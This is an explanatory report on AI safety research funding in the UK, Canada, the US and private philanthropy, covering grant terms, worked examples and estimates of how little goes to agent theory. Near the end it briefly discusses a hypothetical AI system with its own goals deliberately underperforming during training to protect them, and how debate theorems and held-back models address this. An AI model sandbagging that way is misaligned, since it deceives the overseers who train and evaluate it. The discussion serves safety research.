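Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's directors initially chose to focus on known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival. This focus probably discouraged agent theorists, many of whom work on problems they expect to become serious only with more capable systems. CIFAR now says the programme covers short-term and long-term risks, through both fundamental and applied research.

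CIFAR has announced 24 projects in four groups:

| Announced | Projects | Funding for each project |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst projects | $100,000 for one year |
| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | $700,000 over two years |
| February 2026 | 4 Alignment Project grants | $165,000 for one year |
| March 2026 | 8 Catalyst projects on social questions | Up to $70,000 a year for up to two years |

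Together these come to a little over $4 million, or about 15% of CIFAR's $27 million. More grants are likely, since CIFAR has invited proposals, due in April 2026, for up to three more Solution Networks, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*. The institute also looks secure. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that it will share more than $200 million in new commitments with three Canadian AI research centres.

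The first ten projects are all mainly practical, judging by the summaries in Brooks (2025), *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. They include tools for detecting foreign propaganda and a safety system for automated chemistry laboratories. Yoshua Bengio has a grant to train AI to find the hidden reasons behind what people say, as a step towards a guardrail for AI agents. Gillian Hadfield will use debate to assess and improve how AI agents reason about social norms. The theorems about debate won't help her much, because disagreements about norms may have no correct answer.

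Sheila McIlraith's "Formalizing constraints for assessing and mitigating agentic risk" is the closest of the ten to theory. She wants to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules that AI agents must follow and people can read. For example, a hospital's manual might say that nobody may dispense a drug until a pharmacist has approved the prescription. The formal rule would require every "dispense" event to come after an "approve" event for the same prescription, which a program can check automatically, whatever the agent's reasons for acting. The project counts as practical because its promised product is a set of tools. It would count as other theory if it were mainly about the rules.

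The two Solution Networks are even more practical. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes one that will help courts recognise AI-generated evidence and another that will make AI fairer to speakers of Nigerian Pidgin.

### Economists in a call for social scientists

CIFAR reserved its second Catalyst call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), for projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. Because economics is a social science, the call produced two projects in mathematical theory, while the first call produced none. Davidson (2026) describes both projects in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

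Clemens Possnig and colleagues want communities to be able to steer how a language model behaves, taking into account both which options people prefer and how strongly. One of their techniques is quadratic voting, in which everyone gets a budget of credits and k votes on the same question cost k² credits. Each extra vote costs more than the last, with the first costing 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5. People therefore stop buying votes when the next one costs more than it is worth to them, and those who care more buy more.

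Suppose six people slightly prefer an assistant that gives blunt medical advice, and four strongly prefer a gentle one. In an ordinary vote, the blunt assistant wins by six to four. But if each of the six spends 1 credit for one vote, and each of the four spends 9 credits for three votes, the gentle assistant wins by twelve to six. People can manipulate this system with fake accounts, because someone who would get three votes by spending 9 credits through one account can get nine by spreading them over nine accounts. Possnig's team also wants to prevent this, which is harder to do online than in a town hall, where people can check who is voting.

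The other project, "Economic foundations of AI certification", is the closest to agent theory of the North American projects with published summaries. Jesse Perla, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Serena Wang want standards for certifying AI systems to work in particular professions, such as healthcare and finance. Their plan includes evaluating whether a system is economically rational.

Economists usually require at least that choices be consistent. If an AI financial adviser prefers shares to bonds, bonds to cash, and cash to shares, a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it held its original asset again and had less money. A consistency test checks for such cycles. With three options, there are three pairs and eight possible patterns of choices. Only two of these are cycles, so a system that chose at random would pass three times in four. With ten options, there are 45 pairs and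 2⁴⁵ patterns, but only 10! of them fit a ranking, so a random system would pass about once in ten million attempts.

A system that passes the larger test behaves as if it had preferences, at least among those ten options. An agent theorist would also ask whether the same preferences explain what it does elsewhere, and what else a system needs before it counts as an agent. The Canadian team may have to address some of these questions, because a certificate for a financial adviser is of little use if the adviser's preferences change when the market does. The project still counts as adjacent, since its stated aim is to set a certification standard and it takes its idea of rationality from economics.

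## The conditions attached to the grants

The conditions attached to these grants determine, for example, when a small theory group receives its money and what happens if its original question turns out to be the wrong one.

| | ARIA's theory call, 2024 | Alignment Project, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | NSF, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a grant | £3.5 million for an expected 10 to 16 projects | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes more | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more | Just under $1 million on average |
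| Length | About a year, with a possible second | 4 to 6 months expected, longer for some projects | One to three years | Up to four years |
| Who chooses | A programme director, advised by reviewers | A panel, and each funder by its own criteria | The foundation, with outside reviewers | NSF, after peer review |
| What a proposal needs | A problem with formal success criteria | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and a capable team | Engagement with the published agenda and a plausible reduction in risk | A definition of safety for a whole system, and tests |

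ARIA and AISI have both published their contracts, so we can see how the terms would apply to an imaginary group. Suppose Leila and Tom are mathematicians in Leeds with no employer. They want to study logical uncertainty, particularly how a program could assign reasonable probabilities to facts about what it will do next. This would count as agent theory. They would spend £10,000 a month on salaries and £2,000 on rent, software and an accountant.

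### Who may apply

ARIA's theory call was open to individuals. Under its *Individual Grant Funding Letter* (2023), ARIA pays the grant into the researcher's own bank account. Joint applicants can't all sign the letter, because ARIA (2024) asks them to choose a lead and treats the others as subcontractors or sub-grantees. The lead is responsible for the whole grant and, if ARIA demands the money back, must recover the others' shares from them. The lead must also have an accountant certify every year that the money was spent on the project, and must keep the records for seven years.

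In the call, Dalrymple also said he wanted people to spend most of their time on the project and was open to early-career researchers as leaders. He discouraged joint proposals from several institutions, or from people unlikely to work together about once a week. Leila and Tom fit these preferences better than two professors at different universities would.

ARIA mainly funds people in Britain, and it compares a foreign proposal with the best British alternative. Foreign applicants can avoid this comparison if they have a credible plan to set up in Britain and do most of the research there.

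The Alignment Project accepted applications from any country, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked each applicant for the name and registration number of an organisation, which had to be an academic institution, a registered non-profit or a company. AISI's *How to apply* also lists "independent team" among those eligible. A team without a legal entity would have had no organisation to enter on the form, so it would have been safer to have one.

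Applicants without an organisation to receive the grant could have set up a company in the six weeks before the deadline, at their own expense. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lists costs the fund won't cover, which include registering a company, opening its bank account and building its website. For-profit companies also have to accept extra terms. Applicants could instead have found an existing non-profit willing to host them, as Kosoy's ARIA project was hosted by ALTER.

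### Who decides

Dalrymple asked for full proposals in a single round. Applicants had just under seven weeks to write them, and ARIA planned to reply six weeks after the deadline. Experts inside and outside ARIA advised him, and he had to justify his recommendations internally, but he didn't need the reviewers to agree. ARIA expected proposals to "spike", meaning they could be weak on some criteria if outstanding on others. The final choice also depended on how the projects fitted together.

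Having a single director can help an unusual project, because only one person needs to be enthusiastic about it. Dalrymple already knew Kosoy's mathematics and had named it as relevant to his plans. But a theorist whose work did not interest him had no other director in the programme to approach.

AISI first asked applicants for an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and timeline, and 200 on the budget. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor, an expert AISI assigned to the project. A panel that didn't include the sponsors assessed the revised proposals. Leila and Tom, who have no grants office, would probably gain more from a sponsor than a university group would.

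Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria. Whether this helps an unusual project depends on how the funders combine their judgements. Suppose three funders each independently have a 20% chance of wanting to support Leila and Tom. If one willing funder is enough, the pair's chance of funding is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all three have to agree, it is 0.2³, or less than 1%. Real funders would agree more often than independent ones, which would bring the two figures closer together. AISI left the method open in its guidance, but a coalition whose members can issue their own contracts looks closer to the first case.

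### What counts as a good proposal

ARIA asked theorists to define success formally, and Dalrymple gave the example of a construction with three properties that the researchers hope to prove. Leila and Tom can define success this way by promising, for example, a program that always gives an answer, produces probabilities that settle as it runs longer, and prevents anyone who sees those probabilities from winning unlimited money by betting.

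The requirement is much harder to meet for someone who wants to define agency. Working out which properties a good definition should have is most of the research, so she can't list them in the proposal. She could offer test cases instead, such as whether the definition counts a chess program as an agent and not a falling rock. But many bad definitions would pass tests like these.

ARIA was also unlikely to fund approaches that fitted badly with probabilistic or causal modelling. This shouldn't be a problem for Leila and Tom, who want to extend probability theory to questions it handles badly, but a theorist who thinks probabilities are the wrong way to describe an agent's beliefs would have had little chance. The restriction makes sense for a programme trying to build one modelling language, though it excludes some possible accounts of what beliefs are.

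AISI's criteria are closer to those of an ordinary research competition. The hardest criterion for agent theorists to meet is probably actionability. Applicants had to offer tangible outputs, explain how the results would reach the people who need them, and consider the needs of industry or regulators. The first users of Leila and Tom's theorem would be other theorists. Leila and Tom could point out that AISI's own agenda includes a request for a formal language for agents with limited computing power, which should help them on relevance. But a project to develop a better way to detect rare failures would more easily meet both the relevance and actionability criteria.

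### Waiting for the money

Neither funder normally pays in advance. ARIA reimburses researchers quarterly for costs they have already paid and can prove, and agrees to monthly payments only in exceptional circumstances. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after receiving a report on the project's milestones. The template contract of DSIT, AISI's parent government department, requires researchers to pay for the work in full before they claim for it. Claims are due by the tenth working day of the next month, and the department pays within 30 days of approving them.

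Suppose Leila and Tom start in January. If AISI takes two weeks to approve each claim and then uses its full 30 days, the money for January arrives at the end of March, when they have spent £36,000. If ARIA takes a month to pay after each quarter ends, its first payment arrives at the end of April, when they have spent £48,000. They would need savings of this size to begin. To cover the gap with a loan, they would first need written consent under both DSIT's template and ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2023), the contract ARIA expected to use for most theory projects.

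A university can easily pay two salaries for four months, so these rules favour researchers backed by an institution. AISI may make one advance payment in exceptional cases, and Leila and Tom would have good reason to ask for it.

Payment in arrears is common in British public funding. Innovate UK, the innovation agency of the national research funding body UKRI, also reimburses costs quarterly (UKRI, 2025). ARIA consulted philanthropists and venture capitalists when it designed its terms, but it had to follow the Treasury's rules on managing public money (ARIA, 2024). Those rules protect taxpayers from paying for work that nobody does. For a small theory project that risk is low, because almost all the money goes on salaries, and a modest advance would remove most of the difficulty of being paid in arrears.

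ARIA is more generous about what the money covers. Under its cost rules (ARIA 2023), a small organisation could add 25% of its labour costs and 5% of its other costs for overheads, without proving them. AISI offers 20% of labour costs. On salaries of £10,000 a month, that is £2,500 from ARIA and £2,000 from AISI, which would exactly cover Leila and Tom's other costs. Both funders let organisations claim a different rate if they can justify it. ARIA also pays universities the full cost of their research, partly because some universities are less able than others to subsidise it from other income.

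AISI promises in its guidance to cover all eligible costs, but DSIT describes the grant in its template as only a contribution and makes the recipient responsible for finding the rest. The two statements are compatible if the budget includes everything the project needs. Anything the applicants forget is their own problem, because AISI doesn't allow a contingency fund and treats the contract as non-negotiable. (Projects whose money comes from other members of the coalition may have different contracts.)

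Small groups also pay proportionally more for compliance. An accountant's certificate that costs £2,000 takes up 4% of a £50,000 grant but only 0.2% of a £1 million grant, though DSIT accepts it as an eligible cost. A later version of ARIA's standard agreement for organisations (ARIA, 2024) requires £5 million of public liability insurance even for smaller projects, which seems high for theoretical work.

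### Supervision by peers

ARIA reviews projects every quarter. Researchers report on their milestones, spending and what they have learned, then discuss any problems with the programme team. ARIA asks for less paperwork on grants below about £500,000, which would include most of the theory projects. Its directors leave daily management to the researchers, but ARIA tells prospective grant holders that directors step in for critical decisions when necessary.

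Dalrymple added some less common conditions for theorists. They had to meet every quarter and look for ways to make their mathematics compatible, and twice a year they answered a confidential survey about one another. ARIA wanted to know whether other projects were using a researcher's results, whether she was using theirs, how well she collaborated, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about her work.

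Dalrymple described these questions as an attempt to approximate each project's Shapley value. In game theory, the Shapley value is a way to divide the value of joint work among the participants. Each participant's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order in which the participants could join one at a time.

Suppose the programme has three projects. A modelling language and a theory of uncertainty are worth 12 together but nothing separately. Leila and Tom's theorem adds another 6, but only if both of the others exist. The three projects can be added in six possible orders. The theorem adds 6 in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its Shapley value is the average, 12/6 = 2. The other two projects get 8 each.

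This measure makes sense for a programme aiming for one shared language. It suits agent theory less well, because a result that changed how researchers think about goals would score low if nobody could use it in the language. The question about excitement outside the programme partly offsets this, since ARIA also wanted to start a wider research community.

AISI relies more on its own experts. Under DSIT's template, the government reviews each project monthly, and the research sponsor may join progress meetings. At the end, AISI checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. A good sponsor could tell Leila and Tom which version of their theorem would be most useful for alignment, and perhaps introduce them to others who have worked on similar problems. But monthly reviews are frequent for pure mathematics, where a month of good work may produce only a page of failed attempts.

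### When the question turns out to be wrong

In April, Leila notices a problem with the third property that she and Tom promised to prove in their proposal. She considers the question "Will the program give this question a probability below one half?" If the program gives it 0.4, the answer is yes. A bettor who pays 0.4 for a ticket worth 1 if the answer is yes makes a profit of 0.6. If the program gives it 0.5 or more, the answer is no, and a bet on no makes a profit of at least 0.5. Anyone can write endless such questions, so a bettor who sees the probabilities can win unlimited money, and no program can have the third property.

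The trick depends on a bettor who switches abruptly from yes to no when the probability crosses one half. Leila and Tom could get around this by requiring protection only from bettors who change their bets gradually. But that is a different problem, so they have to ask their funder before they work on it.

Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's call that a theoretical project's first problem statement might turn out to be wrong or too hard, and that it could then be better to solve another problem. Leila and Tom would have to discuss the change with him, and probably with other researchers in the programme. They would also need ARIA's written agreement, which a later version of its contract for individuals still requires (ARIA, 2024). ARIA ends a grant for poor performance if researchers miss their milestones and can't find another way to contribute to the programme. Since ARIA doesn't tie its payments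 to milestones, the pair would still be paid for the first quarter.

DSIT's template is much stricter. Recipients may not change the funded work, although the government may change it by giving reasonable notice. A separate clause allows variations that both sides sign, so Leila and Tom could still ask for one. If they started on the better problem without that agreement, they would breach the contract, and the government could stop the grant and demand back what it had already paid. It would normally have to give them a chance to fix the breach first.

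In practice, an AISI sponsor who understood the betting example would probably support the change. The difference between the two contracts matters most if the sponsor leaves or the parties disagree. Leila and Tom could reduce the risk by agreeing on broader milestones at the start, such as "prove or refute" instead of "prove".

Both contracts also allow either side to end the grant even if neither has broken the contract. Under its basic research contract, ARIA must give 60 days' notice, and the government must give 30 working days, or about six weeks. A two-year grant therefore guarantees a researcher much less than two years of income. ARIA may agree to keep paying PhD students until they finish, which matters in mathematics because a student can't easily move a half-finished proof to another project.

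### Who owns a theorem

Ownership matters less to theorists than to most grant holders because nobody can own a mathematical fact, but it does affect papers, software and teaching materials. Researchers keep the rights to their work under both British contracts. DSIT receives a permanent, worldwide licence to use the material in support of other projects, and may sell the material or pass the licence on.

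ARIA went further in its theory call, requiring all researchers to publish papers under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, and to release software under two standard open-source licences. Researchers who patent something must pledge not to use the patent aggressively. Dalrymple wanted people to use the modelling language for purposes such as climate models and insurance, and a single project with restrictive rights could have discouraged them.

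American grant holders have more freedom to restrict access to their inventions. Under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, universities with federal grants, including those from the NSF, can usually keep the patents on what they invent, and the government gets a free licence.

ARIA's basic research contract also requires researchers to report their results publicly within 18 months of the end of the grant. DSIT's template sets no such deadline, although AISI judges proposals partly on how researchers plan to share their findings. An obligation to publish fits the argument that theory deserves public money because everyone can use it. But it could cause difficulty for a theorist who came to think her result would help people build dangerous systems. ARIA allows delays for "some other substantial reason", but she would need its written consent.

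### Do short grants suit theory?

Researchers often complain that short grants with milestones are bad for theory, and both British programmes offered such grants. ARIA's first phase lasted about a year, but ARIA planned to decide on the second phase in March 2025, so theorists who signed contracts in September 2024 had about six months to show results. AISI's cost guidance was written for projects of four to six months, though at least one of its experimental grants lasts two years.

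The best-known evidence on grant design comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two groups of accomplished American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported one group, and it funds people for several years at a time, gives them wide freedom and tolerates early failure. The other group had ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health, with shorter review cycles and more closely defined projects. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, but also more papers that did badly by the scientists' own earlier standards, as one would expect if freedom encourages risk-taking. However, the institute selects scientists for their promise, and no statistical comparison can fully correct for this. The finding may also apply less to mathematicians, who need less time to set up their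 work than people who run laboratories.

Theorems take a long time to prove, but that alone does not make short grants a bad idea. Suppose a problem takes three years to solve on average, and a researcher has a 1 in 36 chance of solving it in any month, however long she has already worked on it. A single three-year grant then has a 64% chance of success (1 − (35/36)³⁶). Six six-month grants to different people have the same chance, because they also fund 36 months of work.

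The result changes if each person needs three months to learn the subject. The long grant then buys 33 useful months and has a 61% chance of success, while the six short ones buy only 18 and have a 40% chance. The gap would be wider if researchers also got better at the problem with practice. Short grants therefore suit people who already know the field and have a well-defined problem, but they are a poor fit for newcomers. This is a problem for AISI, which also invited applications from people just beginning to explore alignment. Its cost guidance makes this worse by excluding training, because it expects teams to already have the skills they need. Renewals would help, but AISI had no second round planned for 2026.

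Kosoy and Appel published results during ARIA's first phase, so a year can be enough for people who have worked on a theory for a long time. Kosoy and Pathak's fast algorithm, however, appeared about a year after that phase ended. Debate was first proposed in 2018, and the theorem that addressed obfuscated arguments came seven years later. Other researchers then had to correct the theorem in 2026. A funder that judged the debate work after six months would have missed both the theorem and the mistake in it.

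Milestones are less of a problem than short grants if the funder accepts a change of direction. They can even help, because a theorist who has to write down what would count as success may notice sooner that she can't achieve it, as Leila did. But milestones may also push researchers to choose problems they can finish on schedule. Monthly reporting makes this more tempting than quarterly reporting does, and a contract that forbids changes makes it even more tempting.

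The funders have reasonable grounds for moving quickly. Most of ARIA's original programme depended on the theory, so Dalrymple needed to know early whether it was working. AI also progressed faster than ARIA expected, and less than two years after the theory call, ARIA cancelled the largest award in the plan the theory was meant to serve. A four-year commitment to mathematics for that plan might have been a poor use of money. This reason for short grants is weaker in agent theory, because a good definition of a goal would be useful under either of ARIA's plans.

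Schmidt Sciences and NSF grants offer enough time to work out such a definition, but NSF wanted guarantees for whole systems, and Schmidt Sciences favours projects that can plausibly reduce the risks of the most capable models. ARIA was more willing to let theorists change their question, but they had to apply again after only about a year. Leila and Tom would probably do best to start with a grant like ARIA's, prove a result, and use it to get a longer grant from a funder that would not have supported the first attempt.

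## How much of the money reaches agent theory

One grant out of 111 went to agent theory: Kosoy's ARIA project on how agents learn in a world too large to describe.

| Programme | Agent theory | Adjacent theory | Other theory | Mainly practical | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's theory projects | 1 | 12 | 9 | 0 | £5.4 million planned over two phases |
| Alignment Project, 11 of 60 grants | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | £27 million for all 60 |
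| Schmidt Sciences, first two rounds | 0 | 1 | 4 | 42 | At most about $20 million |
| NSF, first round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | $10.9 million |
| Canada, other than Alignment Project grants | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 | Up to 3.5 million Canadian dollars |
| Total | 1 | 21 | 17 | 72 | About 77 million US dollars |

The low estimate counts only agent theory, which accounts for one project, or 0.9% of all projects and 2.6% of the 39 theoretical ones. The high estimate also counts adjacent theory, which brings the total to 22 projects, or 20% of all projects and 56% of the theoretical ones. Neither estimate includes DARPA's programmes or NSF's second round.

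The share of the money is harder to work out because few individual grants are public. The ARIA theorists whose grants are unpublished received about £130,000 each on average in the first year. If Kosoy got that much, agent theory's share of the $77 million was about 0.2%. Including adjacent theory raises the share to about 11% if the Alignment Project made only the five adjacent grants in the table, or to about 30% if five in every eleven of its grants were adjacent. Both figures are based on the assumption that these grants were of average size for their programmes.

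Moving the hard cases changes the low estimate a lot in relative terms, but it stays small:

| Classification | Agent theory only | With adjacent theory |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 1 (0.9%) | 22 (20%) |
| Kosoy's project becomes adjacent, because ARIA wanted its mathematics for world models | 0 | 22 (20%) |
| Kosoy's stays, and Van Roy's model of misalignment becomes agent theory | 2 (1.8%) | 22 (20%) |
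| Scientist AI and the Canadian project on certification also become agent theory | 4 (3.6%) | 23 (21%) |
| Two Schmidt projects on goal-directed agents and utility also become agent theory | 6 (5.4%) | 25 (23%) |
| ARIA's projects left out altogether | 0 of 89 | 9 of 89 (10%) |

The last row matters most for the high estimate. More than half of the adjacent projects come from a single ARIA call for a modelling language, and excluding that call halves the share.

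The 49 Alignment Project grants outside the count could change the low estimate more than any of these moves. If six of them were for agent theory, the total would be 7 out of 160 projects, or 4.4%. If 13 were, the share would be nearly 9%, but 11 grants picked at random would then include none of the 13 only about one time in twenty. The 11 grants in the count weren't picked at random, so 9% is a rough ceiling.

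### What private donors pay

Private donors still pay for most agent theory, and the clearest record of their funding is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund's evaluators recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025, all from Jaan Tallinn. About $29 million of that was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

The fund describes most grants only as general support, so sorting them depends on what the recipients are known for. Six recipients work mainly on agent theory: the Eisenstat Research Program ($593,000), John Wentworth ($258,000), the Agent Foundations Field Network ($244,000), David Lorell ($230,000), James Payor ($202,000) and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory ($140,000). Together they were due to get about $1.7 million, or 5% of the round.

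A looser count would add MIRI, ALTER and two other groups that do some agent theory, for a total of $4.5 million, or 13%. That is probably too high, because $1.6 million of it is for MIRI, which has put policy and public communication ahead of research since 2024. About $2.5 million of the total also depended on other donors giving money that Tallinn would match.

Coefficient Giving is a much larger funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. Much of this isn't alignment research. For 2024, Transformer counted only about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight.

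None of the grants Coefficient describes in that post is for agent theory, though two could support theorists. One is $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The other is $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

| Private funder | 2025 | 2026 | Agent theory |
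|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | None among the grants it highlights |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million | $63.1 million in the main round | $1.7–4.5 million in 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $0.7 million recorded | Unknown |
| Lightcone Commons | None | About $45 million expected | No results by 1 November |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | None | About $207,000 by the end of September | Up to all of it |

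Except for Coefficient's totals and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 figure, these numbers come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*. If Coefficient gave nothing to agent theory in 2025, agent theory received between 0.4% and 1.2% of what the two largest funders in the table gave that year. Small grants that Coefficient didn't highlight would raise this share a little. Private donors who know the field well therefore gave agent theory about as small a share as the public programmes did, so how governments work can't be the only reason the share is small.

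In 2020, MIRI announced $7.7 million in funding over two years. That is $3.85 million a year, more than twice what the six recipients were due to get from Tallinn in 2025. Private giving to AI safety has grown greatly since 2020, but little of the growth seems to have gone to agent theory.

The remaining sources are also fragile. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year to AI safety and related causes until 2024, often to individuals, but closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, and many agent theorists work on such grants. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its 2026 recommendation for Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it considered contrary to its values. It had paid him an earlier grant.

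Some new money could make up for this. Lightcone Commons, a fund whose donors include Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI among its evaluators. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on a question that AISI's theoretical agenda leaves out. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) gave $500,000 for 2021–2025 to Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies the decision theory and game theory that AI systems would need to cooperate.

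### Has public money replaced private money?

Public money has added a little to private funding for agent theory. ARIA's one grant was probably about a tenth of what Tallinn's fund recommended for the six recipients in 2025, so it could hardly have replaced private funding. Tallinn's fund also recommended $82,000 that year for ALTER, which hosted Kosoy's project. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund gave other reasons for closing it, although the timing of its decline roughly fits replacement by public money.

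For other theory, private money has started to replace public money. Resolution brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution's grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total. The researchers' departures from AISI may be one reason it has no second round planned for 2026, although AISI hasn't said so.

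This move could hurt agent theorists. AISI's alignment agenda included a formal language for agents with limited computing power, and academics anywhere could apply to work on it. Resolution has more money, but it mainly hires its own staff, and its leaders don't have to fund questions outside their plan.

### Why the share is so small

A subject's share of grants depends on how many people apply and how well they do:

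share of grants = share of applications × relative success rate,

where the relative success rate is the subject's success rate divided by the average. Suppose agent theory wins 1% of the grants. Its applicants might have submitted 1% of the applications and done as well as everyone else, or submitted 4% and done a quarter as well. The funders' announcements give total applications at best, with no breakdown by subject, so the two cases are hard to tell apart.

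Agent theory is a small field, so few grant applications come from it. Shallow Review lists ten papers under agent foundations, six under Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and four on agents that modify themselves. Under *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, it estimates that about ten people work full-time on the theory of strategic AI systems. If 30 of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants had been agent theorists, and they had succeeded at the same rate as the rest, they would have won about two of the 60 grants. The small number of applicants could therefore explain a share of a few per cent without any prejudice against the field.

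But there are more potential applicants than these lists suggest. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which asked for work on one problem about agents, received over 100 applications in its first round and funded eight, with an average grant of $16,500. Some of the applicants were probably beginners or experimenters who couldn't have competed for a grant from AISI, but many people still wanted to work on the problem.

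AISI's preference for underrated areas and for newcomers to alignment probably lowered agent theory's share too. The newcomers brought questions from their own fields, whereas the safety community already had the idea of agent theory.

Open Philanthropy's trouble finding reviewers for MIRI's papers in 2016 suggests that relying on reviewers from other disciplines could be an obstacle to funding agent theory. Tallinn's 2025 round is a better test, because three groups of evaluators could consider nearly all the same applications. The main group, which included Soares and MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, allocated 4.2% of its recommended funding to the six agent-theory recipients. A second group, focused on freedom, allocated 4.9% to them, although neither of its two named members, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, is an agent theorist. The third group, focused on fairness, allocated nothing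 to them.

The third group is only weak evidence for the explanation, because it recommended just $1.8 million in total and had another purpose. At the other groups' rate, the six would have received only about $80,000 from it. The second group is more informative, because it was at least as generous as the group with two MIRI leaders (though those two may have stayed out of decisions about people they knew). Evaluators apparently don't have to be agent theorists to support agent theory, as long as they know the AI safety community.

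The advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI programme also includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, and JueYan Zhang, who runs an AI safety fund. None of the foundation's 47 listed projects is on agent theory. The board may not choose the grants, but unfamiliarity with the subject is at most a small part of the reason for this absence.

The best-documented explanation is that funders want usable results, because they wrote that demand into their calls. ARIA asked for "computationally practicable" mathematics in its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024). Critics had asked whether anyone would be able to use the results, so Dalrymple also moved the call for industrial applications from last to straight after the theory call. He wanted the people with applications to tell the theorists what they needed. UK AISI limited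 the Alignment Project to work that would "develop mitigations" for the risks of misaligned AI. AI Forge's second call offers American universities about $1.5 million each for one year's work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

ARIA funded twelve projects adjacent to agent theory and one on agents, which makes sense for a programme that needs a modelling language but not a theory of goals. A funder's demands can also reduce the number of applications, because a theorist who reads "develop mitigations" may decide not to apply.

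Agent theory's share is small even when a funder doesn't demand usable results. Tallinn's fund gives general support and asks for no mitigations, yet agent theory received only about 5% of its money on the narrow count. The demand for usable results may explain the difference between 1% and 5%, but the size of the field and donors' other priorities must be most of the reason the share isn't larger than 5%.

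Much agent theory describes reasoners that follow exact rules, whereas developers now build AI by training large neural networks. A funder might reasonably doubt that theorems about such reasoners apply to these networks. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research in 2016. According to the grants directory Granted AI, a later technical funding call, now administered by Coefficient, supports work on language models or work with insights that carry over to them. The same call also invites new alignment agendas and work on "conceptual clarity", so it doesn't exclude agent theory.

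Other evidence counts against this explanation. AISI spent years on debate, whose theorems assume players with far more computing power than any real system, so it clearly tolerates idealisation. In its agenda, AISI asks for better foundations for agents because existing theories are too idealised, which is a reason to fund the subject. If doubt explains the low share, it must be doubt about agent theory in particular, and none of the public programmes gives that as a reason.

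Coefficient's staff suggest a further explanation, that their time is scarcer than money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they write that as they came to expect powerful AI sooner, they shifted towards finding people to fill specific gaps for which they hadn't received good applications. To free up staff, they closed an open call for proposals. A grant of $200,000 to one theorist may take as much reading as a grant many times larger to an established laboratory. Most agent theorists work alone or in very small groups, so the field suffers when a funder has a billion dollars to give away and too few staff.

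### Should funders pay for more of it?

Supporters of agent theory argue that the other approaches rely on answers to questions about agents that those approaches don't address. Shallow Review says Kosoy's agenda aims for a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and the AI systems we want. The theory would define what it means for two agents to be aligned, then specify a training process that produces an aligned one. Without a definition of alignment between a person and an AI system, it is unclear what a successful safety method would have to achieve.

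The proposed safety case for debate partly supports this argument, because the safety case could fail if a system with its own goals deliberately underperformed during training to protect them. To rule this out in advance, a theorist would need to know when training produces such goals and have a definition of a goal that applies to a neural network.

Irving's side reasonably replies that safeguards can work without such a definition. Theorems about debate cover any strategy a dishonest debater might use, whatever its motives, and researchers can train models to hold back and then measure how well their methods detect it. ARIA's checker similarly rejects a bad proof no matter why an AI system wrote it. Engineers prefer such guarantees because they don't depend on a correct theory of the system's goals. But the experiments only cover the ways of holding back that researchers thought to train,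 so the agent theorists' objection still partly holds.

The dispute over self-reference is more technical. Suppose an AI system that controls a power grid designs its own replacement. The replacement will act only when it can prove, from a set of axioms, that the action is safe. Before handing over, the old controller uses the same axioms to check that it can trust these proofs. For each action A, it has to prove:

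if the axioms prove that A is safe, then A is safe.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove that A is safe, then A is safe" only if it can already prove that A is safe. The old controller therefore can't approve its replacement's proofs in general and has to find a safety proof for every action itself, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable replacement. It could give the replacement weaker axioms and trust those, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle at MIRI in 2013.

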